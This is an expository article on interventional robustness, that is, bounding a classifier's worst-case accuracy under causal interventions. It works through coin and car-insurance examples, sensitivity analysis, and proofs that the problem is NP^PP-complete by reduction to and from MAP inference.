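# Interventional robustness: guaranteeing a classifier's accuracy when causes in its environment change

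## Why accuracy depends on what causes what

Interventional robustness measures how well a classifier keeps its accuracy when something alters the processes that generate its data. A classifier is a program that takes in facts about a case (the inputs) and guesses the case's true class (the label). For example, it might use a loan applicant's income and existing debts to guess whether the applicant will default. A classifier's accuracy is the share of its guesses that are right.

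Developers usually build a classifier by machine learning, in which a computer searches for a rule that fits many past cases with known labels. They then measure the rule's accuracy on further cases from the same source. Statistical theory justifies expecting similar accuracy on future cases only if they come from the same probability distribution as the past ones, and often they do not. Researchers call a change in this distribution a distribution shift. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the example of a vision system that may fail to recognise a cow on a beach because its training pictures rarely showed cows on beaches.

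*Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska, 2021) studies shifts that come from interventions, which are changes to the processes behind the data, whether made by nature, a policy or an adversary. In the paper's example, an insurer lowers premiums for drivers who have taken a driving class. Taking the class used to be a sign of a cautious driver, but the discount leads risk-seeking drivers to enrol too, so taking the class becomes weaker evidence of caution. Before launching the policy, the insurer would like to know how low its classifier's accuracy could go under the changes it considers possible (formally, the maximum probability of error over a set of interventions). To work this out, the insurer needs to know what causes what, as well as having records of past drivers.

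### Two coins

Two coins, X and Y, each land heads half the time and agree in 90% of tosses, so both land heads 45% of the time, both land tails 45%, and each of the two mixed results occurs 5% of the time. A classifier that sees X and must predict Y does best by predicting whatever X shows, which gives an accuracy of 0.9. How low can the accuracy fall if somebody changes how X is generated?

If X causes Y, it does not fall at all. Picture somebody tossing X, and a machine that reads X and then sets Y to match it nine times in ten. A meddler can load X so that it lands heads with any probability p, but the machine goes on matching as before, and the accuracy is

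p × 0.9 + (1 − p) × 0.9 = 0.9.

If Y causes X, the accuracy can fall to 0. A coin toss now determines Y, and the machine reads Y and sets X. Changing how X is generated therefore means changing the machine, and an intervention can make it always set X to the opposite of Y, so that every prediction is wrong. If the intervention instead disconnected X from Y and set X by a new coin toss, the accuracy would be 0.5.

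Both coins might also copy a hidden coin, Z, with neither affecting the other. If each matches Z about 94.7% of the time, they agree with each other 90% of the time. A meddler who makes X the reverse of Z lowers the accuracy to about 0.05, the share of tosses in which Y differs from Z.

The table gives the lowest accuracy to which the rule "predict whatever X shows" can fall, including when the meddler changes Y instead of X.

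| What causes what | Somebody changes how X is generated | Somebody changes how Y is generated |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 0 | 0.9 |
| Hidden coin Z causes both | about 0.05 | about 0.05 |

The rows differ in their causal graph, a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. No chain of arrows leads back to its start. "Cause" here has the practical meaning given by Schölkopf and von Kügelgen: X has an effect on Y if forcing X to take different values changes the probabilities of Y's values.

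The mechanism of a variable is the process that sets it given its direct causes, and a table of conditional probabilities represents it. In the graph Y → X, the table for X has two rows: a 0.9 chance of heads when Y shows heads, and a 0.1 chance when Y shows tails. Y has no causes in the graph, so its table is the single number 0.5. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of every combination of values:

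P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | direct causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | direct causes of xₙ).

An intervention is a change to one or more of these tables. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, call it a hard intervention if it forces a variable to a single value and a soft intervention if it only changes some of the probabilities. They point out that interventions need not be intentional, since a drift in people's tastes affects the data in the same way as a deliberate change.

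In the graph X → Y, the accuracy stays at 0.9 partly because the machine is equally likely to match X whether X shows heads or tails. Suppose instead that it matches X 99% of the time when X shows heads but only 81% of the time when X shows tails. The accuracy is still 0.9 if X is fair, but it drops to 0.81 if X always lands tails. Changing X leaves the table for Y unchanged, so the accuracy can fall as low as the worst row of that table but no lower. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) warn in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that even when the true relation between input and label stays fixed, a rule learned from limited data may fit it well only where training cases were common, and new inputs may lie elsewhere.

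### What data from one environment leave open

You could not tell from a record of a million tosses which row of the table applies. The probability of two heads is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 whether the first factor belongs to X or to Y, and the other three outcomes also have the same probabilities either way. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) notes that any joint distribution of two variables fits both a model in which X causes Y and one in which Y causes X, so collecting more data does not help. A model with a hidden common cause can also fit. Two classifiers with identical test results can therefore have worst-case accuracies of 0.9 and 0.

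An experiment can distinguish between causal arrangements that produce the same passive records. If we repeatedly force X to show heads, Y will show heads 90% of the time if X causes Y, but still only 50% of the time in the other two arrangements. When experiments aren't possible, extra assumptions are sometimes enough to tell the arrangements apart. With three or more variables, the pattern of which ones are independent given which others rules out some causal graphs, but usually leaves more than one.

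More often, researchers infer the direction of the arrow from how people collected the data. For classifiers that read medical images, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a suspicious mole would not change the biopsy result, so the disease behind that label causes the image. Editing a scan would change the outline that a radiologist draws around a tumour on it, so in that case the image causes the label. The direction can differ even for the same photograph of a mole, depending on whether its label came from a laboratory test or a doctor's visual assessment. A radiologist's report is harder to classify because it seems to follow from the scan, but the radiologist may also have seen blood results. Castro and colleagues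 accept that such cases may have no single correct answer.

Adding experimental results to the other training data is not enough to make a classifier robust. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) reports that existing training methods treat passively collected data and data from interventions alike, even when the causal graph is known, and that their performance on the two differs widely.

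### Why only some mechanisms may change

If every mechanism could change arbitrarily, every classifier would have a worst-case accuracy of 0. An adversary could fix all the inputs at some value, see which class the classifier predicts, and set the label to a different one. Guaranteeing a higher accuracy therefore requires assuming that some mechanisms stay the same, and the usual justification for this assumption is the principle of independent causal mechanisms.

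In Schölkopf and colleagues' formulation, autonomous mechanisms generate a system's variables. Changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were, and knowing one gives no information about the others. They illustrate this with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, but altitude affects temperature through about the same physics in both. A table of the temperature at each altitude in Austria would therefore also work in Switzerland. A table of the likely altitude at each temperature would not, because it also depends on how common each altitude is in Austria.

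In the coin example, if Y causes X and Y is loaded to land heads 90% of the time, only one mechanism changes. The machine that sets X still matches Y nine times in ten. Describing the same change in the wrong causal direction, with a table for X and a table for Y given X, changes every number. The chance that X shows heads rises from 0.5 to 0.82. The chance that Y shows heads rises from 0.9 to about 0.99 when X shows heads, and from 0.1 to 0.5 when X shows tails. Schölkopf and colleagues conjecture that small shifts in real data usually change only a few mechanisms, provided the data are described in the true causal direction.

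Wang and colleagues rely on this idea when they let an analyst name the mechanisms that may change. In the insurance example, a discount gives people a new incentive to take the class, but there is no obvious reason it should change how risk-averse they are or how accidents happen.

However, the principle is an assumption and can fail. *Causal Inference* (2025) derives it from the assumptions that the unexplained influences on each variable are independent and that each mechanism is autonomous. The derivation is sound, but the second assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues defended the two-variable version as plausible for a natural mechanism that does not adjust to its input, such as the cell's machinery for splicing genes, which they expect to work alike across species whose genomes differ. The principle seems less safe where people run the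 mechanism, since a hospital that starts to receive sicker patients may well change how it treats them.

Philosophers have argued over whether a causal system must have parts that can be changed separately, a property they call modularity. In her chapter *Modularity* (2001), whose full title adds that modularity "can - and generally does, fail", Cartwright sets out to show that a system can be causal without it. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward replied to her later comments, conceded gaps in their earlier argument about causation and manipulation, and rebuilt it. An analyst need not take a side, because a guarantee requires only that the mechanisms in question can change separately.

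A more practical difficulty is that the principle can hold for the whole system but fail for the measured variables. In the hidden coin example, an analyst who doesn't know about Z might draw the graph X → Y. If somebody loads Z to land heads every time, the chance that X shows heads rises from 0.5 to about 0.95, and the chance that Y shows heads when X shows tails rises from 0.1 to about 0.95. Two mechanisms that the analyst assumed were independent have changed together. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025) uses such joint changes to test for hidden common causes by comparing data from several places.

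*Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) extends the idea to selection. If a hospital keeps records only of patients above some level of severity, moving that threshold changes the recorded distributions of severity and of everything that causes it. Both methods assume that the true mechanisms change independently, so neither can test that assumption. If an analyst seeking a guarantee allows only one mechanism to change when several will in fact change at once, the worst case they compute may be too mild.

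### Robustness to small changes of a single input

Much of the research on classifier robustness is instead about whether the prediction for a single input, such as one photograph, stays the same under every small change to that input. This approach has the advantage of requiring no causal model, but it ignores the true label because it assumes that a small change never alters it.

The assumption can fail even for pictures. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for small changes to images of handwritten digits that would alter what people see. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, but classifiers built to resist small changes still labelled it a 3. They also examined a classifier with a mathematical certificate that, for 87% of test images, it would keep giving the original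 image's correct label under any alteration that changed no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On images altered within that limit, the classifier's labels matched those of human judges for only 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by people. The certificate was valid, but it guaranteed only that the prediction would stay the same, and that prediction was wrong when the changes had altered the digit people saw.

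When inputs describe people, the main effect of changing them can be a change in the label. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, imagine a software company whose classifier favours applicants with many contributions to open-source projects. Applicants learn this and contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, their skill rises along with the prediction. If skilled engineers merely tend to contribute more, the prediction rises but the applicants' skill does not change. The input changes in the same way in both cases, so whether applicants are improving or just gaming the classifier depends on the causal graph.

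The two coins show that a rule can be robust in one sense but not another. "Predict whatever X shows" fails the single-input test because flipping X flips the prediction. Yet if X causes Y, the prediction should flip, and the rule's accuracy stays at 0.9 however X is set. "Always predict heads" passes the single-input test, but its accuracy falls to 0 if somebody loads Y to land tails. Interventional robustness also has a limit. It measures the share of errors across all cases, so a good value doesn't guarantee a correct prediction for any one applicant or patient.

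Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018) use "interventional robustness" differently in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*. They measure whether the features that a neural network learns stay the same when someone changes an irrelevant factor, such as the colour of an object that a robot has to grasp. Their score does not bound a classifier's accuracy.

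## How the problem is defined

Wang and colleagues turn the insurer's question into a maximisation problem. The analyst supplies the classifier, a causal model, a list of the mechanisms that may change, and a bad event. The answer is the highest probability the bad event can have when those mechanisms change.

### The classifier and its environment

The problem definition represents a classifier only by its decision function, F, which maps inputs to a predicted class. A neural network and a handwritten rule that give the same answer for every combination of inputs therefore have the same decision function and are equally robust. Inputs and classes must be discrete, so an insurer has to sort ages into bands, and a classifier that outputs a score needs a cut-off to turn the score into a class. F stays fixed when the environment changes, so the analysis does not cover a classifier that the insurer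 retrains after the change.

A causal Bayesian network represents the environment. It consists of a causal graph, G, and a probability table for each variable. Each entry in a table is a parameter:

θ(v | u) = the probability that V = v when the direct causes of V have the values u.

The variables are the inputs X, the label Y and the hidden variables H. Wang and colleagues give a small insurance example in an appendix. The inputs are the driver's age, the car model and whether the driver has taken a driving class. The label is whether the driver has an accident, and a hidden variable is whether the driver is risk-seeking or cautious. Age and attitude to risk affect the choice of car, attitude to risk affects whether the driver takes the class, and the car, the class and attitude to risk all affect whether the driver has an accident.

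"Hidden" here means hidden from the classifier, but the analyst knows about the variable and has to supply a table for it. A common cause missing from the graph, like the coin the analyst overlooked, is a different problem.

A causal Bayesian network describes a family of probability distributions, one for each intervention on its conditional probability tables, whereas an ordinary Bayesian network describes only one.

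### Parametric and structural interventions

Let W be the variables whose mechanisms may change. A parametric intervention replaces their tables with new ones and leaves the graph unchanged. The new tables can contain any numbers, as long as each row is a valid probability distribution. In the insurance example, the table for the driving class has one row for cautious drivers, 80% of whom take the class, and one for risk-seeking drivers, 20% of whom do. A discount might raise the 20% to 60%. An intervention could also swap the two rows, or make them equal so that attitude to risk no longer matters. It could not make young drivers more likely to take the class than old drivers with the same attitude to risk, because the table has no rows for age.

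A structural intervention gives a variable in W a new set of direct causes and a new probability table to match. The only restriction is that the new arrows in the causal graph must not create a loop. An insurer that advertised its discount only to drivers under 25 would have reason to allow an arrow from age to the class.

The intervention set contains every intervention that the analyst considers plausible. The definition permits any set, but Wang and colleagues mostly use sets in which the analyst chooses the variables W and includes every possible table for them. In *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits*, Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2022) point out that this treats each mechanism as either known exactly or completely unknown. With such a set, the insurer cannot specify that the share of risk-seeking drivers who take the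 class may rise to 60% but no further. The guarantee therefore covers many changes that nobody expects, and the worst case can be much more severe than anything likely to happen. Wijk and colleagues instead use credal sets, which can limit a probability to a range.

Adding a variable to W can raise the worst case but never lower it, since all the earlier interventions remain available. The set also covers some mixtures of interventions. If one intervention affects a random third of drivers and another affects the rest, the probability of the bad event is a weighted average of the two results, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. This argument fails if the affected third differs from the rest in some relevant way. For instance, if only young drivers hear about the discount, the set includes this change only if the table for the class has age among its causes.

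Much of the literature on causation uses a narrower operation, the hard intervention (or do-intervention), which forces a variable to one value. *Interventions and counterfactuals*, part of the documentation for the statistics package bnlearn, describes it as removing all the arrows into the variable. It is also a parametric intervention in which every row of the variable's probability table gives the same value a probability of 1. The two descriptions are consistent because a variable whose rows are all identical no longer responds to its causes. Qin's *Differential Semantics of Intervention in Bayesian Networks* (2015) also represents an intervention as a change to a table. Parametric interventions are more general because they can also make a variable respond to its causes in a new way.

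### Adding the prediction to the network

To reason about the classifier and its environment together, Wang and colleagues add one more variable to the network: the prediction, Ŷ. It has an arrow from every input, and its table contains only zeros and ones:

θ(ŷ | x) = 1 if ŷ = F(x), and 0 otherwise.

They call the result an augmented network. It assigns a probability to every combination of facts about a case and the classifier's prediction for it. For example, a false negative is the event that the prediction Ŷ is 0 and the true label Y is 1.

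No arrow leaves Ŷ, even though the drivers in the example react to their premiums. The driving class is one of the classifier's inputs, so an arrow from the prediction to the class would create a loop. The analyst instead represents the drivers' reaction as an intervention on the mechanism for the class. Ŷ is never in W, so the set does not include tampering with the classifier.

The interventional robustness value is then

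IntRob(I, e) = the maximum of p(e) over all interventions in I,

where I is the intervention set, e is the bad event, and p(e) is the event's probability in the augmented network after the intervention. Despite the name, a high value means that the classifier is fragile. There is also a yes-or-no version: for a chosen threshold ε, is IntRob(I, e) greater than ε? One harmful intervention is enough to establish a yes. A no is a claim about every intervention in the set, which is part of why the problem is computationally hard.

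The event e is an assignment of values to some of the variables, and p(e) is the share of cases with those values. Wang and colleagues call the probability that Ŷ = 1 and Y = 0 the "false positive rate" in the preprint and the "false positive probability" in the published version. The second name is better, since a false positive rate is normally the share of cases with Y = 0 that a classifier gets wrong. If such cases are rare, a classifier can have a low false positive probability and a high false positive rate, so a bound on the probability is not a bound on the rate.

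### From a bound on errors to a bound on accuracy

In any environment the accuracy and the probability of error add up to 1. It follows that

lowest accuracy = 1 − highest probability of error.

The event "the prediction is wrong" does not assign a value to any variable. With two classes, it covers two separate assignments, the false positive and the false negative. The simplest fix is to add a variable called Error, with arrows from Y and Ŷ, that equals 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The event is then Error = 1, and subtracting its maximum probability from 1 gives the exact lowest accuracy. This works for any number of classes.

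The analyst can also find the highest false positive probability and the highest false negative probability separately and add them. The sum is at least as large as the highest probability of error, so subtracting it from 1 gives a valid guarantee of accuracy. This guarantee is often weaker, because the two maxima may come from different interventions.

In the two-coin example, suppose X causes Y, the rule is "predict whatever X shows", and heads is the positive class. If X always lands heads, 10% of cases are false positives and none are false negatives. If X always lands tails, 10% are false negatives and none are false positives. Adding the maximum shares of false positives and false negatives gives 0.2, which guarantees an accuracy of only 0.8, although no change to X can push the accuracy below 0.9.

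Separate bounds are still useful when one kind of error does more harm than the other. An insurer may lose a customer if it overcharges a safe driver, but it may face a large claim if it undercharges a dangerous one.

### A worked example

In the appendix example, the insurer's rule puts drivers in the low-premium group if they have taken the driving class and are either under 25 with a budget car or over 25 with a luxury car. The bad event is that a driver in this group has an accident. The mechanisms for car choice and for the driving class may change, and the insurer sets its threshold at 0.1.

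The next table gives the probability of an accident, which the interventions leave alone.

| Car | Driving class | Risk-seeking driver | Cautious driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxury | Taken | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Luxury | Not taken | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Budget | Taken | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Budget | Not taken | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Among drivers over 25, 70% of the risk-seeking and 30% of the cautious have luxury cars. Among those under 25 the figures are 20% and 80%. The calculations below assume that half the drivers are over 25 and that 30% of each age group are risk-seeking, because the paper's printed result follows from these values. (The column order in its table suggests that 70% are risk-seeking, which would give a worst case of 0.254 instead.)

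Before any intervention, the bad event has a probability of about 0.019. In the worst case everyone takes the class, everyone over 25 drives a luxury car and everyone under 25 drives a budget car. The probability of an accident is then

over 25: 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.127

under 25: 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.125

and the average over the two age groups is 0.126. No permitted intervention can do worse. A driver contributes to the bad event only by entering the low-premium group, for which there is exactly one qualifying combination of class and car at each age, and this intervention gives that combination to everybody. Since 0.126 is above 0.1, the rule is not robust to this intervention set.

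The worst intervention for the insurer's rule also makes accidents less common. About 19% of drivers have an accident under the original tables, but only 12.6% do after the intervention, mainly because everyone has taken the class. The rule now gives every driver a low premium, so it misses all the accidents, whereas before it missed about one in ten of them. IntRob measures only the event that the analyst names, and that event can become more common while the total harm falls.

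A search through do-interventions alone would have missed the problem. Wang and colleagues give the worst do-intervention as the one in which everyone takes the class and drives a luxury car. Only drivers over 25 then enter the low-premium group, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.127 = 0.0635. That is the worst result from fixing both variables, but fixing the class alone and leaving car choice as it was gives a higher figure, about 0.083. Both figures are below 0.1, so the insurer would wrongly judge the rule robust.

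| Change | Probability of the bad event |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Car choice matches the rule at each age | 0.038 |
| Everyone takes the class and drives a luxury car | 0.0635 |
| Everyone takes the class | 0.083 |
| Everyone takes the class and car choice matches the rule | 0.126 |

The do-interventions miss the worst case because the rule depends on how age and car are paired, and forcing one car on everybody cannot produce the worst pairing at both ages. Their advantage is that there are far fewer of them to search. There are four ways to fix both variables, compared with 64 ways to fill the six rows of their tables with zeros and ones.

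The choice between parametric and structural interventions can matter just as much. Suppose that car choice had originally depended on attitude to risk but not on age. A parametric intervention could not then match cars to ages. Its worst case would put all risk-seeking drivers in luxury cars and all cautious ones in budget cars, with everyone taking the class, for a probability of 0.0775. A structural intervention that added an arrow from age to car choice would bring the worst case back to 0.126. With a threshold of 0.1, the rule would pass if the analyst allowed only parametric interventions and fail if the analyst also allowed that arrow.

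### Why adding up single changes is not enough

Sensitivity analysis, which predates the interventional robustness problem, is a method for studying how a Bayesian network's conclusions depend on the parameters in its probability tables. *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (Kjærulff and van der Gaag, 2000) distinguishes one-way analysis, which varies a single parameter, from n-way analysis, which studies the joint effect of varying several.

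Chan and Darwiche (2004), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, use sensitivity analysis to find the changes that would bring a probability to a desired level. In one of their examples, a blood test for pregnancy is positive and a urine test is negative, and the network puts the probability of pregnancy at 90%. One way to raise this to 95% is to cut the blood test's false positive rate from 10% to at most 5%. Another is to cut its false positive rate to 5.8% and its false negative rate from 30% to 19.1%. When several changes would work, Chan and Darwiche look for the one that disturbs the network least. IntRob is the reverse problem of finding the most damaging result that a given set of permitted changes can produce.

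Their method relies on a convenient fact: the probability of any event is a linear function of each single parameter. In the insurance example, let s be the share of risk-seeking drivers who take the class and c the share of cautious drivers who do. With everything else at its original value,

p(e) = 0.078s + 0.00455c.

With the original shares, s = 0.2 and c = 0.8, the probability is 0.019. It rises to 0.050 if the discount raises s to 0.6, and to 0.083 if everyone takes the class. The effects of s and c add because they are in different rows of the same table and no driver is both risk-seeking and cautious. An analyst can therefore safely study the rows of a single table one at a time.

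Across tables this no longer works. If car choice changes so that it matches the rule at each age, the formula becomes

p(e) = 0.105s + 0.021c.

A rise in the number of drivers taking the class now does more damage than before. Chan and Darwiche's equation for changes to two tables therefore has a term for each change and another containing their product. Measuring each change separately and adding the results leaves out the product.

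The omission can cause a large error. Suppose a bad event happens exactly when two independent variables both equal 1, and each equals 1 in 10% of cases, so the event has a probability of 1%. Forcing either variable alone to 1 raises the probability to 10%, a rise of 9 percentage points. Adding both rises to the original 1% gives a predicted probability of 19% when both variables are forced to 1, but the actual probability is 100%.

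In the insurance example the separate effects are about 0.063 for the class and 0.019 for car choice. Adding them to the starting value gives

0.019 + 0.063 + 0.019 = 0.101,

which falls short of the true worst case by 0.025. The shortfall comes from drivers who had neither taken the class nor bought the car that the rule favours at their age. Changing only one of the two facts leaves them outside the low-premium group, so neither separate calculation counts them. An insurer with a threshold of 0.11 would have passed the rule.

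The sum can also be too high, because if either of two changes would be enough to cause the bad event, adding counts some of the same cases twice. The sum is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound.

For small changes the product term is often minor. Chan and Darwiche describe a network for fires in a building. When people are leaving but there is no smoke, the probability of a fire is 5.2%. To bring it down to 2.5%, they lower the prior probability of fire from 1% to 0.61% and raise that of alarm tampering from 2% to 2.56%. In their formula, the product term accounts for only about 4% of the required shift. In the insurance example, where an intervention can replace whole tables, it accounts for about 23% of the rise. Ignoring interactions is therefore more dangerous for the large changes in an intervention set than for the small adjustments that sensitivity analysis usually examines.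 Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier methods had different aims and were not built to give worst-case guarantees.

An exact sensitivity analysis would keep all the product terms and give the right answer for parametric interventions. But each additional table multiplies the work by roughly the size of that table, so Chan and Darwiche recommend checking only small groups of tables that seem relevant. Kjærulff and van der Gaag describe another option, uncertainty analysis, which captures interactions by varying all the parameters at once through random sampling. A finite sample can still easily miss the worst case, especially when that case lies at an extreme, as in the insurance example, where every driver has to take the class and every car has to match the rule.

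## How hard the worst case is to find

The worst intervention in the insurance example is easy to spot. In a larger network, the analyst has to search for it, and the difficulty depends on how the table entries combine to give p(e).

### The probability of an event as a polynomial

Adding up the products of table entries for every combination of values in which an event happens gives the event's probability. The network polynomial is a single formula that covers all events:

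l(λ, θ) = the sum, over all combinations v₁, …, vₙ, of λ(v₁)θ(v₁ | u₁) × … × λ(vₙ)θ(vₙ | uₙ).

Here uᵢ stands for the values of the direct causes of Vᵢ, and λ(v) is 1 if the value v is compatible with the event and 0 otherwise. *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Darwiche, 2013) converts networks into polynomials of this kind and uses their partial derivatives to answer questions about probabilities.

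The insurance example has five two-valued facts about each driver, so it has 32 products. The prediction adds none because the inputs determine it. The switches leave four of these products for the bad event, an accident in the low-premium group. The factors below are, in order, the probabilities of the driver's age, attitude to risk, car, class and accident.

| Driver | Product | Value |
|---|---|---|
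| Over 25, risk-seeking | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.40 | 0.00840 |
| Over 25, cautious | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.01 | 0.00084 |
| Under 25, risk-seeking | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.30 | 0.00720 |
| Under 25, cautious | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.05 | 0.00280 |

They add up to 0.01924, the starting value of about 0.019 given earlier.

### Why tables of zeros and ones are enough

Each product contains exactly one entry from each table, so two entries from the same row never multiply each other. If everything outside one row stays fixed, then

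p(e) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + aₖθₖ + b,

where θ₁ to θₖ are the entries of that row and the other letters are constants. The entries add up to 1, so apart from b this is a weighted average of the a's. It is highest when the entry with the largest a equals 1 and the rest equal 0.

We can take any worst intervention and replace its changed rows, one after another, with rows of zeros and ones chosen in this way. No replacement lowers p(e), so the result is a deterministic intervention that is just as bad. Wang and colleagues can therefore ignore intermediate probabilities when they search for the worst case. The argument holds only if the intervention set allows every possible table. If the insurer ruled out shares above 60%, the worst value for that row might be 60%.

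The argument does not show which intervention is worst, because the most harmful choice for one row can depend on the choices for the others. Suppose a bad event always happens when two variables both equal 1, happens half the time when both equal 0, and never happens otherwise. If both variables start at 0, changing either one alone lowers the probability of the event from 0.5 to 0, but changing both raises it to 1.

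### Counting the deterministic interventions

A deterministic intervention on a variable picks one value for each combination of its causes' values. If the variable and its m causes each have two possible values, there are 2^m combinations and therefore 2^(2^m) interventions.

| Direct causes | Rows in the table | Deterministic interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
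| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 |

If several variables may change, the total number of interventions is the product of the numbers for each variable. One of Wang and colleagues' tests used a more detailed car insurance network, in which six variables with a total of 248 table entries have about 10^36 interventions. A computer that checked a billion every second would need about 3 × 10^19 years to check them all.

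The worst case can be easy to find even when there are many possible interventions. If only one mechanism may change, the effects of its rows add, so the analyst can choose the best value for each row separately. With five causes, this means comparing 64 coefficients instead of 4.3 billion interventions, and the coefficients are partial derivatives of the kind that Darwiche computes. The problem becomes hard when several tables change together. To measure how hard, Wang and colleagues compare IntRob with a problem of known difficulty.

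### The MAP problem

MAP (maximum a posteriori inference) is the problem of finding the most probable values of some variables in a Bayesian network, given evidence about others. In symbols, it asks for the values q of the queried variables Q that maximise

P(q, e) = the sum of P(q, r, e) over all values r of the remaining variables.

Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, give the example of diagnosing a machine. An engineer observes how the machine behaves and wants to know which parts are faulty, but not what signals pass between them, so the calculation sums out the signals.

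Summing over some of the variables can change which answer is most probable. Suppose that, given the evidence, a part works with probability 0.6, split equally among three possible signals, and is faulty with probability 0.4, always with the same signal. The most probable combination of state and signal has a faulty part, with probability 0.4, compared with 0.2 for each combination in which the part works. After summing over the signals, the most probable state is that the part works, with probability 0.6.

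Computer scientists classify such problems by the kind of work they involve. An NP problem may have a huge number of candidate solutions, but checking any one of them is quick. The standard example is deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. A PP problem involves counting, such as deciding whether more than half of the assignments make the formula true. An NP^PP problem combines the two, because there are many candidates to search and checking each one requires a count. The standard example is deciding whether some assignment to the first few variables makes the formula true under more than half of the assignments to the rest.

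Park and Darwiche prove that the yes-or-no version of MAP is NP^PP-complete, meaning it is one of the hardest problems in that class. It is still NP^PP-complete when there is no evidence, every variable has two values and every probability is close to one half. If the query covers every unobserved variable, so that nothing needs summing out, the problem is only NP-complete. Parameter tuning, which looks for changes to table entries that bring a probability to a desired level, is also NP^PP-complete, according to *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022).

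### Solving MAP with IntRob

Wang and colleagues show in Theorem 1 how to rewrite any MAP problem as an IntRob problem and vice versa. To go from MAP to IntRob, they add two variables for each queried variable V: a copy with the same possible values as V but no causes, and a check, with arrows from V and the copy, that is true exactly when the two agree. Only the copies may change, and the bad event is that the evidence holds and every check is true.

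Consider a MAP problem with one queried variable: given that a driver has had an accident, is the driver more likely to be risk-seeking or cautious? Under the original insurance tables, summing out age, car and class gives

P(risk-seeking and accident) = 0.3 × 0.505 = 0.1515

P(cautious and accident) = 0.7 × 0.0604 = 0.0423.

The answer to the MAP problem is therefore "risk-seeking". Now add a copy that takes the value "risk-seeking" with probability t, regardless of the driver. The probability that a driver has an accident and the copy matches the driver's attitude is

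0.1515t + 0.0423(1 − t).

Setting t to 1 gives the highest value, 0.1515. IntRob equals the maximum in the MAP problem, and the copy's value in the worst intervention is the MAP answer.

The copy leaves every original mechanism unchanged. Changing the drivers' attitude directly would instead give the probability of an accident if everyone were risk-seeking. That probability is 0.505, but it doesn't account for how rare risk-seeking drivers are.

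### Solving IntRob with MAP

In the other direction, each row of a changeable table becomes a variable. The insurance example has six changeable rows, four for car choice and two for the driving class. The variable for "car choice of a cautious driver over 25" is luxury or budget, each with probability one half, and determines which car those drivers get. A full assignment to the six row variables therefore specifies one deterministic intervention. These are the query variables in the MAP problem, and the bad event is the evidence.

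Each assignment has a probability of 1/64 before the evidence, so every answer is 1/64 of the corresponding IntRob figure. The worst case of 0.126 becomes about 0.00197, and the insurer has to divide the threshold of 0.1 by 64 as well. (For one changeable variable, the constant in the paper's proof is 2 to the power of the number of causes. It should be 2 to the power of the number of rows. The slip does not affect which intervention is worst.)

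Built directly, this construction would need very large tables. A variable with four two-valued causes has 16 rows in its original table, so it would receive arrows from 16 row variables as well as its four causes, and its new table would have 2^20 rows, about a million. Wang and colleagues avoid this with selector nodes, arranged like a knockout tournament. Each selector takes two candidate values and one cause, and passes on one of the candidates depending on the cause's value. For car choice, two selectors use the driver's age to reduce four candidates to two, and a third uses attitude to risk to choose between them. With four causes, 15 selectors with eight rows each replace the million-row table.

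Together, the two constructions show that the yes-or-no version of IntRob is NP^PP-complete when the set contains every parametric intervention on the chosen variables. The proof does not treat structural interventions separately, but if the analyst has fixed the new set of causes, adding the extra arrows in advance turns the structural intervention into a parametric one.

### Treewidth

Treewidth is a better guide than size to how hard a network is to compute with. It measures how far the network is from being a tree. To find it, we link each variable to its direct causes, link causes that share an effect, and ignore the directions of the arrows. We then remove the variables one at a time, linking all of a variable's remaining neighbours to each other before we remove it. The width of a removal order is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when it is removed, and the treewidth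 is the smallest width of any order. A chain has a treewidth of 1, and five variables that are all linked to each other have a treewidth of 4. The insurance network, including the prediction, has a treewidth of 3.

Standard methods compute a single probability in roughly n × z^(w+1) time, where n is the number of variables, z the largest number of values a variable can take and w the treewidth (de Campos, 2010, *New Results for the MAP Problem in Bayesian Networks*). Doubling the number of variables doubles the time, but with two-valued variables, so does adding just one unit of treewidth.

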